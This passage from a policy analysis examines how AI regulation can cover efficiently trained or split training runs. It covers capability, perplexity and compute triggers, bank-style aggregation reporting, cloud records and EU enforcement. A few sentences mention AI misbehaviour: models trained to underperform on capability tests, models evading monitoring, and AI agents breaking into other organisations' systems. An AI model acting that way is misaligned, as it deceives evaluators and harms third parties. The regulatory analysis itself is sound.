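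Regulators still have other ways to reach small deals. When the Court ruled, several member states already had "call-in" powers, which let the national authority demand notification of a deal below the usual thresholds. Italy has had them since 2022 and Denmark since July 2024. In 2024 Italy used its power to examine Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission approved it, but Nvidia contested the referral in court. National authorities can also challenge a completed merger as an abuse of a dominant position, whether or not the companies had to notify it, as the Court had confirmed in Towercast (2023).

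Article 51 of the AI Act expressly grants the power to designate models, so Illumina does not threaten it. The judgment is more relevant to a law such as California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone. California's attorney general could not treat the model in Case E as covered merely because it was as capable as the models the legislature had in mind. Nor could an official make up for the lack of a designation power by interpreting "computing power" broadly.

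An express power can also be too vague. A clause letting a regulator designate "any model of concern" would provide the necessary authority, but developers would have almost no way to tell which models it covered. Annex XIII gives more guidance, although it does not specify how to weigh its factors or how many a model must meet.

### Tests of capability

The most direct trigger for Case E would be what the model can do. Executive Order 14110 included a capability-based definition alongside its compute threshold. *Legal Considerations* notes that it covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding ways to break into computer systems. The Commerce Department was to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them, with 10^26 operations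 as the interim threshold.

Dangerous capabilities are expensive to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures what the model adds. Some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A law could refer to those capabilities, but a developer would know whether its model had them only after training it, and a rule that starts with an expensive trial would burden many developers whose models prove harmless.

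General benchmarks are cheaper but go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A trigger of 85% would have identified GPT-4 as exceptional in 2023, but it would now cover many models and could not distinguish the strongest.

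Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the law. If a certain score showed that a model was dangerous, the trigger should cover every model that reached it, however many did. An MMLU score doesn't show this. MMLU could at most help a regulator pick out the leading models of a given year, and it would need to be replaced often for that purpose.

The performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 avoided some of these problems because it depended on what a developer could reasonably expect of its model. The developer in Case E would probably have been covered before training began, because it knew how efficient its methods were. The test compared models with those of 2024, so progress elsewhere would not have taken the developer out of the law's scope. The test's weakness is the word "reasonably". A developer whose model turned out better than forecast could say that nobody would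 have expected this, and only its internal forecasts would show whether that was true.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity, a measure between computation and capability, as the shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI later published a statement. *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

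Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If a text has N tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all the tokens)

perplexity = e^loss.

A better model has a lower loss because it gives the right token a higher probability. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, the perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

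Loss would have an advantage over compute as a trigger for legal duties because it measures the trained model, regardless of how many runs or operations produced it. If the developer in Case E achieved its result through better pretraining, its model would have the same loss as one that took twice the computation, and the law would treat them alike. In a comment collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR staff member, speaking personally, similarly thought perplexity was much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs more reliably than particular abilities, so many would know before a large run whether the duties were likely to apply.

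Comparing loss per token between companies needs care because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 1,000 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second model crosses a limit of 0.70. A regulator can largely remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same unpublished text.

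A more basic difficulty is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. Kaplan's reply in December also compared GPT-4o with o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison with o3, which scores 149. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a loss trigger would have registered almost none of the progress between them.

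### How easily developers could game it

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it misses reinforcement learning and is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. According to 凤凰网科技, he thinks this would cost almost nothing.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would spot that at once. The average is also sensitive to less extreme failures. If a model has a loss of 0.66 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the remaining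 1%, its overall loss is

0.99 × 0.66 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.75,

which is on the other side of a limit at 0.70.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal any ability the developer had hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have legitimate reasons to switch to a training method that predicts several tokens at once, even though the switch could worsen its score. A regulator would then have to judge why the company switched, and this question of purpose is also what makes structuring cases so hard. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, partly because they expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and the industry to amend the standard.

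Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens after pretraining. They find it plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

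These objections are stronger against a limit than against a trigger. Pachocki proposed a line that developers would not cross, so a company could lose its next product by crossing it. A trigger would only impose duties, which gives a developer less reason to distort its training. If a law applied to any model that met either the compute test or the loss test, gaming the loss test would not exempt a model from the compute test, so coverage would be no weaker than it is now. But if a law replaced the compute test with the loss test, Kaplan's objection would be close to decisive, because hiding a low loss could be as easy as dividing a training run.

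Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall capability would cover Case E however the developer achieved its efficiency. All three measures need judgement, so they suit a regulator's designation decision better than an automatic threshold.

### A trigger for Case E

The possible triggers differ most in when a developer can know the answer.

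| Trigger | When the developer knows | Result in Case E | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Before training | Not covered | Efficient models escape |
| Compute threshold lowered to 10^25 | Before training | Covered for now | Covers weaker models, and efficiency soon overtakes it |
| Expected performance equal to a fixed earlier model | Usually before training | Covered | Disputes about what was reasonable to expect |
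| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured after | Covered if the gain came from pretraining | Misses reinforcement learning and is easy to game |
| Capability tests | After training | Covered | Expensive, and a developer can train a model to do badly |
| Designation | When the regulator decides | Covered | Delay and litigation |

The law could combine a test of expected performance with designation by the regulator. A developer would have to notify the regulator when its own forecasts or tests indicate that a model will perform as well as models above the compute threshold. The regulator would then have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to decide whether to designate the model, using tests of capability and, where useful, loss. The full duties would apply once the regulator designated the model and gave its reasons. Only a failure to notify would lead to a fine, and the developer's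 own records would usually show whether it had known that the model was likely to perform that well.

This would leave an honest developer little risk of a surprise penalty, which was the concern in Illumina, and start the process much earlier than if the regulator had to discover the model after release. But 90 days is short for a contested decision, and the developer could release the model in the meantime unless the law made it wait. A legislature might let a developer offer the model through its own service during the review, since it can withdraw the model later, but require it to wait before publishing the weights.

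Much of this needs no new legislation in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them took effect in August. The Commission can also adopt delegated acts that change the compute threshold or add benchmarks and indicators. According to its guidelines, the duty to notify depends on computation only because no such act exists yet. By adding a benchmark for expected performance, the Commission could require the developer in Case E to notify it at 5×10^24 operations, half the present threshold. In California, the legislature would have to amend SB 53, because the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition.

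## What regulators must be told to detect a split

An aggregation rule works only if someone can see all the parts. The developer in Case A knows that its three runs add up to 1.2×10^26 operations. A cloud company that rented it the chips for one run knows of only 4×10^25. The regulator may know of none of the runs if it relies on developers to report crossing the threshold. Financial regulators have the same problem with cash, and American law makes banks do much of the aggregation.

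### How banks put the pieces together

For a large cash transaction, a bank first records the person at the counter, called the conductor, and the person whose money it is, called the beneficiary. It must also add up each person's cash over the day. The Treasury introduced this duty in 1987 to deal with split transactions, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

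A bank must automatically file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash deposits total more than $10,000 in a day. It uses its judgement to decide when to file a suspicious activity report, which explains why it suspects a crime, including structuring (splitting transactions to avoid the automatic report). Cash deposits of $8,000 on each of three days trigger no automatic report, but a bank that notices the pattern may have to report it as suspicious.

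Each bank still sees only its own part, so the reports go to one database, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which police and other agencies can search. Investigators can also use FinCEN to ask almost 14,000 institutions whether they have dealt with a named suspect. They did so 1,065 times in fiscal 2025 and received 64,259 positive answers, about 60 per request, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks may also share information with each other if they register, and more than 7,200 institutions have. But only about 1.4% of the year's suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing.

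Banks have found it difficult to add up cash transactions by conductor, the person who brings in the cash. One large bank told GAO that it records that person's identity for amounts of $500 or more, in case later deposits take the total over the limit. Three other large banks don't record it for amounts below $10,000. Two banks suggested adding up by beneficiary alone. That approach would suit training compute, because the person who orders the chips matters much less than the company whose model is trained on them.

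### How many reports anyone uses

American institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's search system from 2014 to 2023. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer of these reports each year.

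Suspicious activity reports take more work. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, studied more than 640,000 of them from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up by law enforcement. Banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report, it found, while FinCEN had estimated 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At the banks' figure, 4.8 million reports would take 103 million hours, a year's work for about 50,000 people. This total is probably too high, since many of the reports come from casinos and other businesses outside the survey, and the institute has an interest in showing that reporting is burdensome.

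A report that nobody follows up may still have been worth filing, because the bank cannot know which ones will matter. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report, although banks file far more of the latter. Per report filed, a suspicious activity report was therefore about

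(0.893 / 4.8) / (0.092 / 21.5) ≈ 43

times as likely to start an IRS investigation. The comparison is rough, because some investigations began with reports from earlier years. Cash reports also help after an investigation has started, and two thirds of the IRS's new investigations had a main subject who appeared in one. Federal agencies have no consistent way of tracking what becomes of money-laundering cases, as GAO has pointed out, so it is hard to say whether the whole system is worth its cost.

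Training compute would produce far fewer reports than cash does. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 publicly available models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Even if each had taken ten reportable runs, the regulator would have received fewer than 800 reports in all, which a small office could read. Automatic reports therefore make more sense for compute than for cash. Suspicious activity reports make less sense, because a cloud company would see too few large training runs to learn which ones are unusual. The company should be allowed to report a suspicion, but fining it for missing one would encourage it to report everything.

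### Notice and records from the developer

The EU already requires developers to give notice when they cross its threshold or learn that they will. This helps little against splitting, because a developer that counts each run separately will conclude that it has nothing to report. The remedy is to require a short notice at a threshold well below the one for the full duties. If the full duties began at 10^26 operations, a developer would have to file a notice once the total used to produce a model's weights passed 10^25. The regulator would then learn of all three runs in Case A. The notice would impose no safety duties, so a developer would gain much less by avoiding it than by avoiding the full duties.

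A duty to keep compute records should also start at the lower figure, or the companies whose status is most in doubt will have no records to show. The European Commission expects providers to document how they estimated their compute, but a regulator also has to be able to check a company that says it is exempt. California's SB 53 relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and on government bodies to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the law works.

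### What cloud companies can report

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already know what hardware each customer has rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its compute without reading the customer's code or data. The paper proposes that cloud companies keep records of how much compute customers use, verify who those customers are and, in some cases, cut off those that break the law.

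The United States began to turn part of this into law. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any that trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports, but it did not necessarily end the proposed identity checks, which also rested on a 2021 order. Even if finalized, the rule would have missed an American developer in Case A because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model.

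Identity checks also need information about ownership. The three companies in Case B would be genuine customers using their real names. American companies do not usually have to name their owners publicly, as GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) notes, so a cloud company would have to ask each large customer who controls it and who it is training the model for.

Cloud companies could exchange this information as banks do, but they compete with each other, and some also develop AI models. A system of requests like FinCEN's would work better. The regulator would name a developer, and each cloud company would tell the regulator how much compute it had supplied to that developer, so no company would learn about its rivals' customers.

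Any central collection of records can also leak. In February 2026 the Treasury's inspector general found several deficiencies in how FinCEN manages access to sensitive financial records, according to Orrick's *Treasury’s OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026). Leaked compute records could reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model and how efficient its methods are. A regulator can limit the damage by holding only the short notices and requesting the detailed records from the developer when it needs them.

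### Whistleblowers

An employee may know of a connection that doesn't appear on any invoice, such as an agreement to combine three companies' models. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals from whistleblowers in fiscal 2025 and has proposed rules for paying awards. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and separate channels for public complaints and for companies that build on a provider's model.

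For compute thresholds, legal protection for people who report a split needs to extend beyond a laboratory's safety staff. The engineers who schedule the chips, the finance staff who pay for them and the cloud company's employees are the most likely to notice a divided training run. Protection should also apply at companies that say they are below the threshold. Otherwise, employees would have to prove that the law covers their company before they could safely report that it does.

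### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model under Article 93. Ignoring a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, as Stan reported. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback when those are not enough.

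The AI Office used those powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

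Virkkunen did not mention training compute. The requests may have touched on it, since Mätzler says the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and training compute is the main criterion. But the public accounts give no sign that the AI Office asked any provider to show how its training runs were connected. Its priorities were understandable, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The AI Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

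Those incidents also exposed a possible limit on the powers. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that this leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model that a company is still testing. The same doubt applies to the unreleased teacher in Case C. The AI Office can ask the student's provider how it generated the training data, because the student is on the market, but the provider might refuse to hand over the teacher's training records. A legislature could prevent this by extending the AI Office's power to the records of any model that contributed to a released one.

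### When detection is feasible

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examined whether cloud records could reveal that a developer had split its training to avoid regulation. They concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They based this on analysis under stated assumptions, not on a trial with real cloud customers.

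They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies identify their customers, record what those customers use, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They would count detection as a success if it forced the developer to take three years or more, because the model would no longer be at the frontier.

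Most of the technical pieces already exist, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that cloud companies only partly report to each other or to a central body. They consider the main obstacle political. Two common situations also weaken the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Developer with its own data centre | Developer that trains in another jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies can host the training | True, but the developer is one of them | True, but some of them answer to other governments |
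| The host identifies its customer | Fails, because there is no outside customer | Depends on local law |
| The host records usage | The records exist, but the developer controls them | The records may exist where the regulator cannot demand them |
| The host reports to a central body | Fails unless the law covers internal use | Fails unless governments agree to share reports |

Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them, so they argued that the reporting rules should cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Such a company would still be reporting on its own conduct, so the regulator would need independent evidence, such as chip invoices, electricity records and site inspections.

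A duty on the developer covers more training abroad than a duty on the cloud company. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission can therefore ask that company for records of a run in Texas or Singapore, even if the Commission has no power over the data centre. This does not help with a model that nobody offers in the EU. Heim and colleagues warned that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted similar rules.

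### A record for each training run

The developer has to record which weights each run started from, because that decides whether the runs in Case A count together. Cloud records cannot replace the developer's own. A bill would not show the starting weights, and according to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company cannot verify detailed properties of a job, such as what data it used, without access to the customer's code and data.

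| Record for each run | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|
| Dates, location and hardware | Whether the run matches bills, chip purchases and electricity use |
| Operations performed, and how the developer calculated them | The run's contribution to the total |
| Fingerprints of the starting and final weights | Whether the run continued from an earlier one or merged several |
| Any model that generated training data, with the tokens generated and kept | Whether the new model is a student, and what else its teacher did |
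| The companies that ordered, paid for and control the result, and their owners | Whether affiliates or partners trained parts of one model |
| The planned length, any declared cap, and the reason for stopping | Whether the developer always intended to continue |

A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. If the final fingerprint of one run matches the starting fingerprint of another, the second run continued from the first, and the regulator can establish this without holding the weights. A developer that claims to have started from random weights can record the settings that generated them, so that an inspector can generate them again and compare the fingerprints.

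The total for a model is then

total = sum of the operations in every distinct run behind its weights.

The word "distinct" matters when models share an ancestor. Suppose the three companies in Case B had all started from one base model that took 2×10^25 operations, and each had added 2×10^25 of its own. Each model would have a total of 4×10^25, and the three totals would add up to 1.2×10^26, but that sum counts the base model three times. The four distinct runs come to 8×10^25, which is below the threshold. Regulators can therefore use good records to clear developers as well as to detect splitting.

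In Case D, the second company cannot produce the original developer's records, so it should only have to record which model it downloaded, the total the developer published, and how much it added. If the developer published no total, the second company should say so, and the regulator can ask the developer.

Fingerprints can't help a regulator find a run that the developer left out of its records, but the regulator can compare the recorded runs with all the computing the developer had. At the rated speed Heim and Koessler give, an A100 performs about 1.1×10^18 operations an hour. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of 4×10^25 operations takes about 90 million chip-hours. Suppose a developer's bills show 300 million chip-hours, of which its records assign 90 million to one such run and 60 million to serving customers. The remaining 150 million would be enough for about 6.7×10^25 more training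 operations, which would bring the total above 10^26.

The developer may have used those hours for small experiments or left the chips idle, so the gap only gives the regulator a reason to ask. If a developer owns its data centre, the regulator can make the same comparison by replacing the bill with the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available.

Developers already need much of this information to manage their hardware and resume interrupted runs, so keeping it should cost little compared with the training. They should keep each run's record for as long as anyone is training from its weights, because a run from four years ago still counts toward a model that continues from it today.
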